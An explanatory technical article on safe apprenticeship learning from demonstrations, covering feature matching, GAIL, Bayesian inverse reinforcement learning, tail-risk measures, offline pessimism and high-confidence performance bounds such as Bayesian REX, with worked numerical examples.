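# Safe apprenticeship learning without a simulator: performance bounds, tail risk and offline methods

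## What apprenticeship learning is and what it uses a simulator for

Apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning or learning from demonstrations, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a person's demonstrations or preferences, without being given an explicit goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks nobody can write that rule down, and demonstrating the behaviour is easier. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians, the curb and perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could say with confidence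 how much weight to give each.

Safe apprenticeship learning also aims to avoid bad outcomes. A program may infer the wrong goal from the demonstrations, or face a situation that none of them covered, and good average performance doesn't rule out a bad outcome in either case. Most methods that address this problem use a simulator or trial runs in the real world. Whether they could work without these depends on what they use them for.

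### States, policies and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the learner picks an action, and transition probabilities determine the next state. A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, whose return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return.

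In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation, the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions are steering into one of three lanes and driving off the road on the left or the right. The state includes the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "in a collision".

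A cut-down version shows the arithmetic. Let being in the right lane carry a weight of 1 and a collision a weight of −10, with a discount factor of 0.9. The car spends two steps in the right lane, then swerves into the middle lane and hits someone. Its discounted total for the right lane is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, its total for collisions is 0.81, and its return is 1.9 − 8.1 = −6.2. Averaging such totals over all the trajectories that a policy might produce gives the policy's feature expectations:

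$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w is the list of weights. The demonstrator's wishes affect the value only through w, while the policy and the dynamics of the world affect it only through the feature expectations μ. If two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε under every weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. A learner that closely matches the demonstrator's feature expectations can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without learning the demonstrator's weights.

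In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the two drove the simulator for two minutes in a "nice" style, avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane. The demonstrator spent 60% of the (discounted) time in the right lane, 20% in the middle, 13% in the left and 7% on the right shoulder, with no collisions. The learned policy's shares were 60%, 23%, 9% and 8%, with a collision value of 0.0001. Under the weights that produced the policy, and counting only the six features whose figures Abbeel and Ng print, demonstrator and learner both score about 0.021. The algorithm also learned a "nasty" style well, hitting as many cars as possible, so a policy that matches its demonstrator is only as safe as that demonstrator.

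### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. It needs no simulator or trial runs. Its weakness is that errors compound. In driving, for example, a small mistake takes the car to a position that the demonstrator never occupied. The training data contain no correct action for that position, so the next action may be worse still. A later section on what cloning guarantees covers how fast such errors can grow.

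Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and then finds a good policy for that reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm first picks the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses a reinforcement learning solver to compute the best policy for those weights, estimates that policy's feature expectations, and repeats these steps until the margin drops below ε. On a 128 by 128 grid, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the demonstrator's action in every state it recognised. But the solver was given the transition probabilities, which the copying program did not use. Abbeel and Ng state that they did not try to learn these probabilities from the demonstrations.

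Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns a policy from demonstrations without first inferring a reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. The paper proves that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to a search for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. GAIL runs that search with two neural networks. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy network then shifts towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Each round begins with new trajectories from the current policy.

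GAIL performed well on hard simulated tasks. On a humanoid body, it matched the demonstrator with every number of demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never passed 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but many environment samples, about as many as ordinary reinforcement learning had used to train the demonstrator from the true reward.

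### Two likelihoods for an unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning rarely has a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four states in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, from which chance leads on to any of three. A high reward at any one of those three would explain the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep a probability distribution over reward functions, the reward posterior, which combines a prior with a likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under each candidate reward. The likelihood of demonstrations D under a reward R can be written as

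$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\Big(\sum_b e^{\beta\,[Q^*_R(s,b)-Q^*_R(s,a)]}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return, under the reward R, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b available in s. A higher β means more confidence in the demonstrator. If two actions have optimal Q-values of 2 and 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

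Q\* is hard to compute because it depends on what would have happened after actions that the demonstrator did not take. Computing it means solving the whole decision problem, and doing so again for each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume the dynamics are known and sample from the posterior with a random walk through the space of rewards. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the work by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when a step in the walk makes it suboptimal. Later samplers need less computation. The one in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, has a much simpler computation at each step and scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems.

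Preferences lead to a different likelihood. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, ask which of two trajectories a person prefers and score a candidate reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons from 1952. The probability that the person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

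where R(τ) is the plain sum of the candidate's rewards along the trajectory. If the totals are 3 and 1 and β is 1, the model gives the higher-scoring trajectory an 88% chance of winning. Every state in the formula is one that somebody has already recorded. Nothing in it refers to a road not taken, so the calculation needs no transition probabilities and no new trajectories.

### Three jobs for the environment

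The methods described so far use the environment, or a substitute for it, for three purposes, one of which is inferring the reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needs the dynamics to compute Q\* for this step, but the preference likelihood can be evaluated without them.

Apprenticeship learning also uses a simulator to evaluate policies. Even when the reward weights are known exactly, calculating a policy's value requires its feature expectations, which depend on the states the policy visits. The usual way to estimate them is to run the policy many times in the simulator and average the results. A performance bound is a claim about a policy's value, so any method that offers one must evaluate the policy somehow. Cloning can produce a policy without this step, but it then gives no estimate of how the policy will perform.

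The last job is optimising a policy, which means comparing the consequences of many possible behaviours, most of which the demonstrator never showed. Abbeel and Ng's solver does this with known transition probabilities, and GAIL does it with fresh rollouts (new runs of the policy). A change that removes the need for the environment in one job may not remove it in the other two.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the environment. With a simulator, the learner can pick any state and action and sample what happens next, any number of times. In online learning, the learner can choose only its actions, and it sees their results in sequence. In offline learning, it has a fixed set of past records that it cannot add to.

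### Measuring bad outcomes

Safety methods need a measure of how bad a policy's returns can get. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns: −40, −10, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 13. The mean is 1, which doesn't show that two of the returns are negative.

Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of a stated worst share of outcomes. For the worst 20%, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) defines it as the largest number that the return equals or exceeds with probability at least 80%, which here is 2. Another convention uses the last outcome inside the worst share, which would give −10. The difference is visible because there are only ten outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average within the worst share, here the average of −40 and −10, or −25. CVaR is more informative about rare disasters because it reflects how bad they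 are. If the −40 became −400, the VaR would stay at 2 but the CVaR would drop to −205.

There is a small trap in computing it. The textbook formula, the mean of all outcomes at or below the VaR, works for continuous distributions but would here sweep in the 2 and return −16. Brown, Niekum and Petrik use a version that works for lists of samples as well:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma - X)\big]\Big)$$

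With α = 0.8 and σ = 2, the average shortfall below 2 is 5.4, and 2 − 5.4/0.2 gives the correct value, −25. Some papers write this level as 0.8 and others as 0.2, so it is safer to say "the worst 20%" in words.

The same ten numbers can represent either reward uncertainty or outcome randomness, which researchers call epistemic and aleatoric risk. Under reward uncertainty, each number is the policy's expected return according to one candidate reward function, and the numbers vary because we don't know what the demonstrator wants, such as whether driving on the shoulder is fine or terrible. Under outcome randomness, the reward function is fixed, each number is the return from one run, and the numbers vary because of chance events, such as whether the car ahead brakes. More demonstrations or preferences can reduce reward uncertainty but not outcome randomness. A policy with a good CVaR over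 reward functions can still crash occasionally, because each candidate's expected return is an average over all runs, including those that crash.

### Learning from logs alone

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline reinforcement learning as learning from previously collected data without gathering more. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate this restriction with clinical trials and online teaching, where the patients and students are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of their biology or psychology, and an online algorithm would experiment on them before it had learned much. Collecting logs of normal operation avoids this risk because it changes no decisions. Fully offline apprenticeship learning has less information than offline reinforcement learning because its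 logs contain no rewards, though people may still label or compare the recorded trajectories.

How much can be learned from a log depends on its coverage, meaning how fully it contains the states and actions that a new policy would visit. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the new policy's visit frequency to the log's. If a policy would spend 10% of its time on the shoulder and the logged drivers spent 1% of theirs there, the ratio is at least 10. If they never went there, it is infinite. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of samples sufficient to find a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to this ratio for the optimal policy. When the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the log.

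Where coverage is thin, some actions will have overestimated values by luck, and an optimiser tends to pick them because it chooses the highest estimate. Online learners can tolerate this, and even encourage it by adding a bonus to uncertain actions, because trying those actions corrects the error. For offline learning, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) turned the bonus into a penalty in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. This approach, called pessimism, gives a policy a lower score where the data contain little information about its consequences. Suppose staying in lane has an estimated value of 5 from 1,000 records, driving on the shoulder has an estimated value of 8 from 4 records, and the penalty is 10 divided by the square root of the number of records. Staying in lane then scores 4.7 and the shoulder scores 3, so the policy stays in lane. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*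 (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy also passes up unfamiliar actions that are good. Pessimism guards against uncertainty about the dynamics, which is separate from uncertainty about the reward and from chance.

### The 2021 claim

In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) reviewed existing methods for safe apprenticeship learning. Some estimate which actions are risky and ask a person for help, some optimise for tail risk instead of expected return, and some put high-confidence bounds on the learned policy's performance. Shin et al. wrote that all of these methods depend on "either an accurate dynamics model or direct interactions with the environment". They proposed learning the reward from a person's comparisons of recorded trajectory segments and learning the policy by offline reinforcement learning.

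Shin and colleagues' claim is about whole methods, and a method that needs a model or interaction may not need them for every job. They count the preference-based work of Brown and colleagues among such methods, but its reward inference needs neither, so the dependence must come from the other two jobs. Shin and colleagues also cite earlier work that learned offline from logs, which either handled only simple environments with discrete actions and hand-made features, or required expert demonstrations or explicit reward labels.

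"Safety" also has two meanings here. Safety while learning means that no partly trained policy does harm. Safety of the deployed policy means that the finished policy behaves acceptably. Learning from logs is safe in the first sense almost by definition, because the policy does not act until training is over, and this is the kind of safety that Shin and colleagues emphasise. But learning from logs does not limit what the policy does once deployed. Training in a simulator is harmless too, and developers can also test the finished policy there, though the test is only as good as the simulator.

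The safety of methods that call on an expert can depend heavily on that expert being present. These methods build on DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act and has an expert supply the right action for each state the learner reaches. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which adds a second network to predict when the learner's steering will stray too far from the expert's and gives the expert control when it does. In a racing simulator, a network trained only by cloning drove perfectly with this addition, with the expert in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. The expert was a rule-based controller that could read the simulator's true state, used in place of a human driver. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a method on robot arms that calls a person when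 a state is unfamiliar or when the robot seems unlikely to finish its task. On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in 20 of 20 with a person on call. A physical surgical robot routing a cable succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in 15 of 15 with help.

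## Bounding a learned policy's loss from a few demonstrations

Before letting a robot work alone after five demonstrations of a task, a user may want to know how much worse than ideal its policy could be. The usual measure is policy loss, the value of the best possible policy under the demonstrator's reward minus the value of the learned policy. Because the reward is unknown, we can't calculate this loss exactly, but we can bound it. Older guarantees hold for every reward that the features can express, but they need thousands or even millions of demonstrations. Newer bounds cover only most of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and can need only a handful of them.

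### Guarantees from matching features

The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng looks for a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, because its value is then within ε too. This reasoning treats the demonstrator's feature expectations as known. In practice the learner averages them over m demonstrated trajectories, and an average over a few trajectories can be well off. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of bounded samples strays far from the true mean. Abbeel and Ng apply it to each of the k features and add up the chances of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy does at most ε worse than the demonstrator if

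$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With four features, a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 1,624,056 demonstrations. The tolerance is strict, at half a percent of the maximum return of 20 for this discount factor. This many demonstrations are sufficient, but may be far more than necessary. In Abbeel and Ng's own grid experiment, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance.

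Averaging the demonstrator's features takes only the recordings, but finding and evaluating a new policy in every round needs the environment.

Matching features also ties the learner to the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this limit by treating the problem as a game. The apprentice picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward weights under which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. In each round the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did poorly. The final policy ψ, a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds, satisfies

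$$V(\psi) \;\ge\; V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and v\* is the margin by which the best possible apprentice beats the demonstrator under the worst weights. This margin is never negative, because for any fixed reward some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. It can be large. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used a demonstrator who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate exactly. The game-playing method drove at medium speed, with no collisions and no trips off the road. If the designer doesn't know the sign of any feature, each one can go in twice, once negated, but then v\* is zero and the algorithm only mimics the demonstrator.

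Leaving aside approximation errors, the formula for the number of demonstrations is the same as before, except that 18 replaces the factor 2k. This guarantee therefore needs fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features. In the four-feature example, the number rises to 3,654,126.

Both algorithms assume known transition probabilities, but Syed and Schapire also sketch a version without them. This version estimates the probabilities from the demonstrator's trajectories and uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often. In the estimated model, every other action leads to a fictitious "dead state", which is an early form of pessimism. The method needs neither a simulator nor new rollouts, so it is a partial exception to Shin and colleagues' 2021 claim. However, the sufficient number of trajectories grows with the cube of the number of states,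 and for a 9-by-9 grid that cube alone is 531,441.

### The largest feature gap

A designer with a fixed set of demonstrations has a slightly different problem, which is to find out how bad one particular policy could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first derive a simple worst-case answer. Let μ\* be the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ(π) the policy's. If the absolute values of the reward weights must sum to 1, the reward that makes the policy look worst puts all its weight on the feature where the two differ most:

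$$\max_{\|w\|_1=1} w\cdot(\mu^*-\mu(\pi)) \;=\; \max_i\,|\mu^*_i-\mu_i(\pi)|$$

For Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driver, the largest gap among the six features they report values for is in the left lane, where the demonstrator spent 13.25% of the discounted time and the learner 9.04%. The learner is therefore at most 0.042 worse than the demonstrator under any weighting of those six features. Abbeel and Ng's argument uses the Euclidean distance between the two sets of feature values, which gives a looser bound of 0.051.

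The reward behind the 0.042 is implausible, however, because it puts all its weight on the left lane and none on collisions, though the demonstrator spent two minutes avoiding cars. The feature gap doesn't reflect this evidence because it compares only totals, not the demonstrator's choices in each state. It also bounds the loss against the best possible policy only if the demonstrator was optimal, requires whole trajectories, and is affected by any error in the estimate of μ\*. The recordings provide the demonstrator's totals, but estimating the policy's totals requires a dynamics model or rollouts.

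### Sampling rewards and sorting losses

Brown and Niekum's main bound concentrates on rewards that the demonstrations make plausible. It has four steps, and the first two need the environment.

1. Draw N reward functions from the reward posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends more time at likelier rewards. Each new candidate requires a fresh Q\*. **Needs a dynamics model or interaction.**
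2. Calculate the policy's loss under each sampled reward R, which is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of the policy under test. **Needs a dynamics model or interaction.**
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest. Needs neither.
4. Take the k-th loss on the list as the bound. Needs neither.

The position k comes from the formula

$$k=\Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil$$

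where α is the share of rewards that the bound should cover, 1 − δ is the desired confidence and z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 samples, and the bound should cover all but the worst 5% of rewards with 95% confidence. The obvious choice is the 950th loss, but it would be too low about half the time, since chance decides how many of the samples land in the tail. The number of samples below the true 95% quantile has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of √47.5, or about 6.9. Adding 1.645 standard deviations and subtracting the half gives 960.8, which rounds up to 961. The bound is the 961st loss, with 39 larger losses above it.

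The first 95% refers to uncertainty about the reward, and the second refers to sampling error, which more computing reduces. With 10,000 samples the position is 9,536, so the safety margin shrinks from 1.1% of the list to less than 0.4%. The calculation assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk resemble each other. Brown and Niekum therefore ran the walk for 10,000 steps in their grid experiments, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th step after that.

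Because each loss compares two expected returns, the bound covers uncertainty about the reward but not randomness in outcomes. The sampling is also slow, and the section on Bayesian REX describes a much faster version that uses preferences.

### Two tests

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight features, and the learner had to infer the features' weights. Moves slipped sideways 30% of the time. The discount factor was 0.9, and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. To compare the bound with the older guarantee, they produced the policies with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and rearranged Syed and Schapire's formula to give a loss for a fixed number of demonstrations.

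| Demonstrations | Sampled bound, worst 5% excluded | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 bound that the sampling method gets from one. In these worlds, rewards differ between cells by at most 1 and the discounted number of steps is 10, so no policy can lose more than 10. The older formula's figures in the table all exceed that limit, which makes them uninformative. By the same scaling, it would need more than 200 demonstrations to give a bound below 10.

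The sampled bound exceeded the true loss in 98% of the worlds, and a stricter version that excluded only the worst 1% of rewards exceeded it in all of them. Brown and Niekum also tested policies they had deliberately damaged by changing the best action to a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the bounds still held more than 95% of the time. After only one, all but the strictest version held less often as the damage grew.

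In the second test, Brown and Niekum ranked policies on a simulated highway with three lanes and a verge on each side. They supplied one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. They then bounded the loss of three ready-made policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature gap | Sampled bound, worst 5% excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
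| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature gap ranks the safe policy last, below the policy that tries to hit cars. This happens because the demonstrator used all three lanes while the safe policy mostly used one, and lane features accumulate at every step while collisions are occasional. The sampled bound ranks the policies correctly because the demonstrator's choices in traffic make it unlikely that collisions are harmless.

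The highway had no table of transition probabilities, so Brown and Niekum estimated Q\* by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that works by trial and error. This test therefore replaced the dynamics model with interaction in a simulator. They also showed that the bound can guide improvements to a policy. On a small grid, they repeatedly changed the action in one cell, choosing the change that lowered the bound most. The resulting policy kept away from a terrain that the demonstrator had avoided, because that terrain could have been much worse than it seemed. The section on BROIL covers methods that directly optimise a policy's performance under bad but plausible rewards.

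### What the guarantee depends on

The 95% is a share of the reward posterior, so it is only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind that posterior, including the prior. In the grid tests, Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same set over which they assumed a uniform prior. The good coverage is therefore evidence that the method works when the prior is right, but it doesn't show what happens when real demonstrators have preferences that the prior makes unlikely.

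The choice of features matters even more. If a demonstrator cares about a passenger's comfort and no feature records it, none of the sampled rewards will include it. The sorted losses may then look reassuring, and further sampling will not reveal the omission. An error in the dynamics model has a similar effect, because every loss is then calculated with the wrong dynamics.

The last assumption is about the demonstrator's skill, which the parameter β represents in the likelihood. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1. The likelihood gives the worse action a probability of 38% when β = 5, but only 0.7% when β = 50. With the higher β, a single mistake therefore counts as strong evidence that the demonstrator preferred the action taken by mistake.

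Brown and Niekum measured the effect with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature gap. At β = 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations, the bound often fell below the true loss. This error is hard to notice because the bound gets smaller as β rises, so overconfidence in the demonstrator looks like a better policy. Brown and Niekum left the choice of β for a particular person and task to future work.

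### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

A bound on loss can also tell a robot when to stop asking for help. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the bound after new demonstrations and stop once it falls below a threshold. A threshold in raw reward units would mean little to a user, because multiplying a reward function by ten changes the loss but not the best behaviour. They therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

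$$\text{normalised loss}=\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

A value of 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. The scale is easy to read, but a low threshold can still permit a large loss. If random behaviour is catastrophic, a threshold of 0.3 allows a policy to fall 30% of the way from optimal performance to catastrophe. Trinh and colleagues also offer a version that stops when the robot beats a known baseline policy by a chosen percentage, which suits a user who already has a safe but mediocre policy.

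They compared the loss-based rule with two simpler ones on a grid, a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot that had to avoid lava. One stopped when several new demonstrations in a row left the policy unchanged. The other held back some demonstrations and stopped when the policy matched them all. On the grid and driving tasks, the loss-based rule almost always identified the right moment to stop and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-back test. The held-back test was about as accurate, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Stopping when the policy stayed unchanged required few demonstrations on those tasks but was much less accurate, because a policy can stop changing merely because consecutive demonstrations repeat the same information.

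Eleven people then taught the robot on the grid and the driving task, without knowing which rule was in use. With a threshold of 0.3, the loss-based rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states on the grid and 25% on the driving task. The other rules needed between 45% and 69%. Participants rated the policies learned with the loss-based rule slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Their demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time on the grid and 8% on the driving task. In a separate simulation, the loss-based rule stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases when up to about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and became less reliable above that level.

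Trinh and colleagues also list how many demonstrations the older guarantees would require. For a threshold of 0.1, these are the 1,624,056 and 3,654,126 given above. The comparison is rough, because those formulas appear to treat 0.1 as a loss in raw reward units, whereas the stopping rule uses normalised loss. But the demonstration counts differ by several orders of magnitude, so this mismatch hardly changes the conclusion.

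A robot can save further effort by choosing what to ask. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to select queries that should reduce the risk of a large loss. Trinh and colleagues applied this idea to the grid and driving tasks, asking for a demonstration in the state with the highest bound. This reduced the share of states where demonstrations were needed by about 13%.

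The robot still needs the environment, because after new demonstrations it must sample the posterior again, find a new policy and evaluate it under every sampled reward. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot can optimise policies, with or without a model, and suggest that progress in offline reward and policy learning makes this realistic, but all their own tests use a simulator.

### Primal-dual bounds and their simulator

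*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) keeps the older kind of guarantee, relative to the demonstrator and valid for every reward in a class, but obtains it with less computation. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and its method searches directly over occupancy measures. A list of visit frequencies is an occupancy measure only if the flow into each state balances the flow out, and these balance conditions involve the transition probabilities. The method turns the conditions into penalties, which gives a minimax problem. It adjusts the visit frequencies to lower the cost relative to the demonstrator, while adjusting the cost weights and penalties to raise it. An approximate solution gives a policy without the need to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

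With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's cost is at most

$$\rho(\pi_E)+\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\alpha^*$$

where ρ(π_E) is the demonstrator's cost and α\* is zero or negative, reflecting any room for improvement on the demonstrator. The term ε_approx measures how badly the chosen features represent visit frequencies and value functions. The designer can't always know it beforehand, because one version of it depends on the policy that training happens to produce.

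The word "efficient" refers mainly to computation. The number of rounds depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which matters when there are too many states to enumerate. The method does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed. For eight cost features, total costs between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5,170 trajectories.

Kamoutsi and colleagues describe their method as model-free, and the learner can't ask the demonstrator for more data. But they assume access to a generative model, which is a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action. The algorithm calls this simulator in every round to estimate its updates. A car on a real road, for example, can't be restarted a few thousand times from any traffic situation the learner chooses. The 2021 bounds therefore fit Shin and colleagues' description of methods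 that depend on a model or interaction.

The dynamics matter only because actions affect later states, so the learner doesn't need to know them in a one-step problem, such as choosing an answer to a question. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) bounds the learner's total shortfall in reward in this setting when the class of candidate rewards is known, even if the demonstrator is suboptimal. Over T questions, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the square root of T times the logarithm of the number of candidates.

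*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) gives two algorithms for problems with many steps, neither of which needs a generative model. The main algorithm runs its current policy in every round and learns from the resulting transitions, so it needs ordinary interaction but no resets to arbitrary states. In place of a generative model, the paper assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features and that every policy produced during training explores all of those features. The offline variant uses only the recorded trajectories and keeps the learner close to the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Its theoretical guarantees are similar and are also relative to the demonstrator.

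In tests with neural networks, the offline variant was competitive with the best offline imitation methods of the time. It reached the demonstrator's level on the Atari game Pong, playing from images, using 200,000 recorded state-action pairs. On simulated walking robots, Viano and colleagues could no longer compute the policy update exactly, so they approximated it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. That algorithm needs fresh samples, which made the method online again.

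## Inferring the reward from ranked demonstrations (Bayesian REX)

The bound that Brown and Niekum published in 2017 requires new optimal Q-values for every reward the sampler evaluates. These are quick to compute on a 9-by-9 grid, but for a video game played from screen images, one set can take hours or days of training. In 2020, Brown and colleagues removed this step with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which infers the reward from ranked demonstrations using only recorded trajectories. The method's other steps still use the game. Its lower bounds on performance were informative for some policies and misleading for others.

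### The evaluation problem

Brown and colleagues first define the problem of high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. The user has a policy π, a set of demonstrations D, a performance measure g and an acceptable failure rate δ. The task is to calculate a number ĝ from the demonstrations such that

$$\Pr\big(g(\pi, R^*) \ge \hat g(\pi, D)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where R\* is the demonstrator's true reward. In the experiments g is the policy's value and δ is 5%, so ĝ is a lower bound that should hold with 95% confidence. An early version of the work, Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, points out that this is harder than the matching problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. There the data contain samples of the true reward, and the evaluator typically knows the policy that collected them.

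The 2017 bound was an upper bound on the policy's loss compared with the best possible policy. Bounding the value instead saves computation, because computing the loss requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward. But it gives the user less information, since a user who knows only that a policy's value is at least 30 can't tell whether another policy could reach 300.

### Sampling rewards from recordings

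Reward inference has five steps, and none of them needs a simulator, a given dynamics model or new rollouts.

1. Collect demonstrations and rank them. The Atari experiments used 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, which form 66 pairs.
2. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to turn each state into a short list of features φ(s). In the Atari games, a state is four consecutive greyscale frames and the list has 64 numbers.
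3. Freeze the network except for its last layer, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s).
4. Add up the features along each demonstration τ and store the totals, Φ_τ.
5. Sample the weights w by MCMC, using the preference likelihood.

With stored totals, the likelihood of the preferences becomes

$$P(\mathcal P, D \mid w)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi_{\tau_j}}}{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi_{\tau_i}}+e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi_{\tau_j}}}$$

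where each pair (i, j) records that the person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i. To score new weights, the sampler multiplies them by the stored totals and never runs the network again. For 12 demonstrations and 64 features, that takes 768 multiplications.

Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor for a single sample. The five minutes don't include training the features, which took 60,000 updates on a graphics processor but is needed only once per game.

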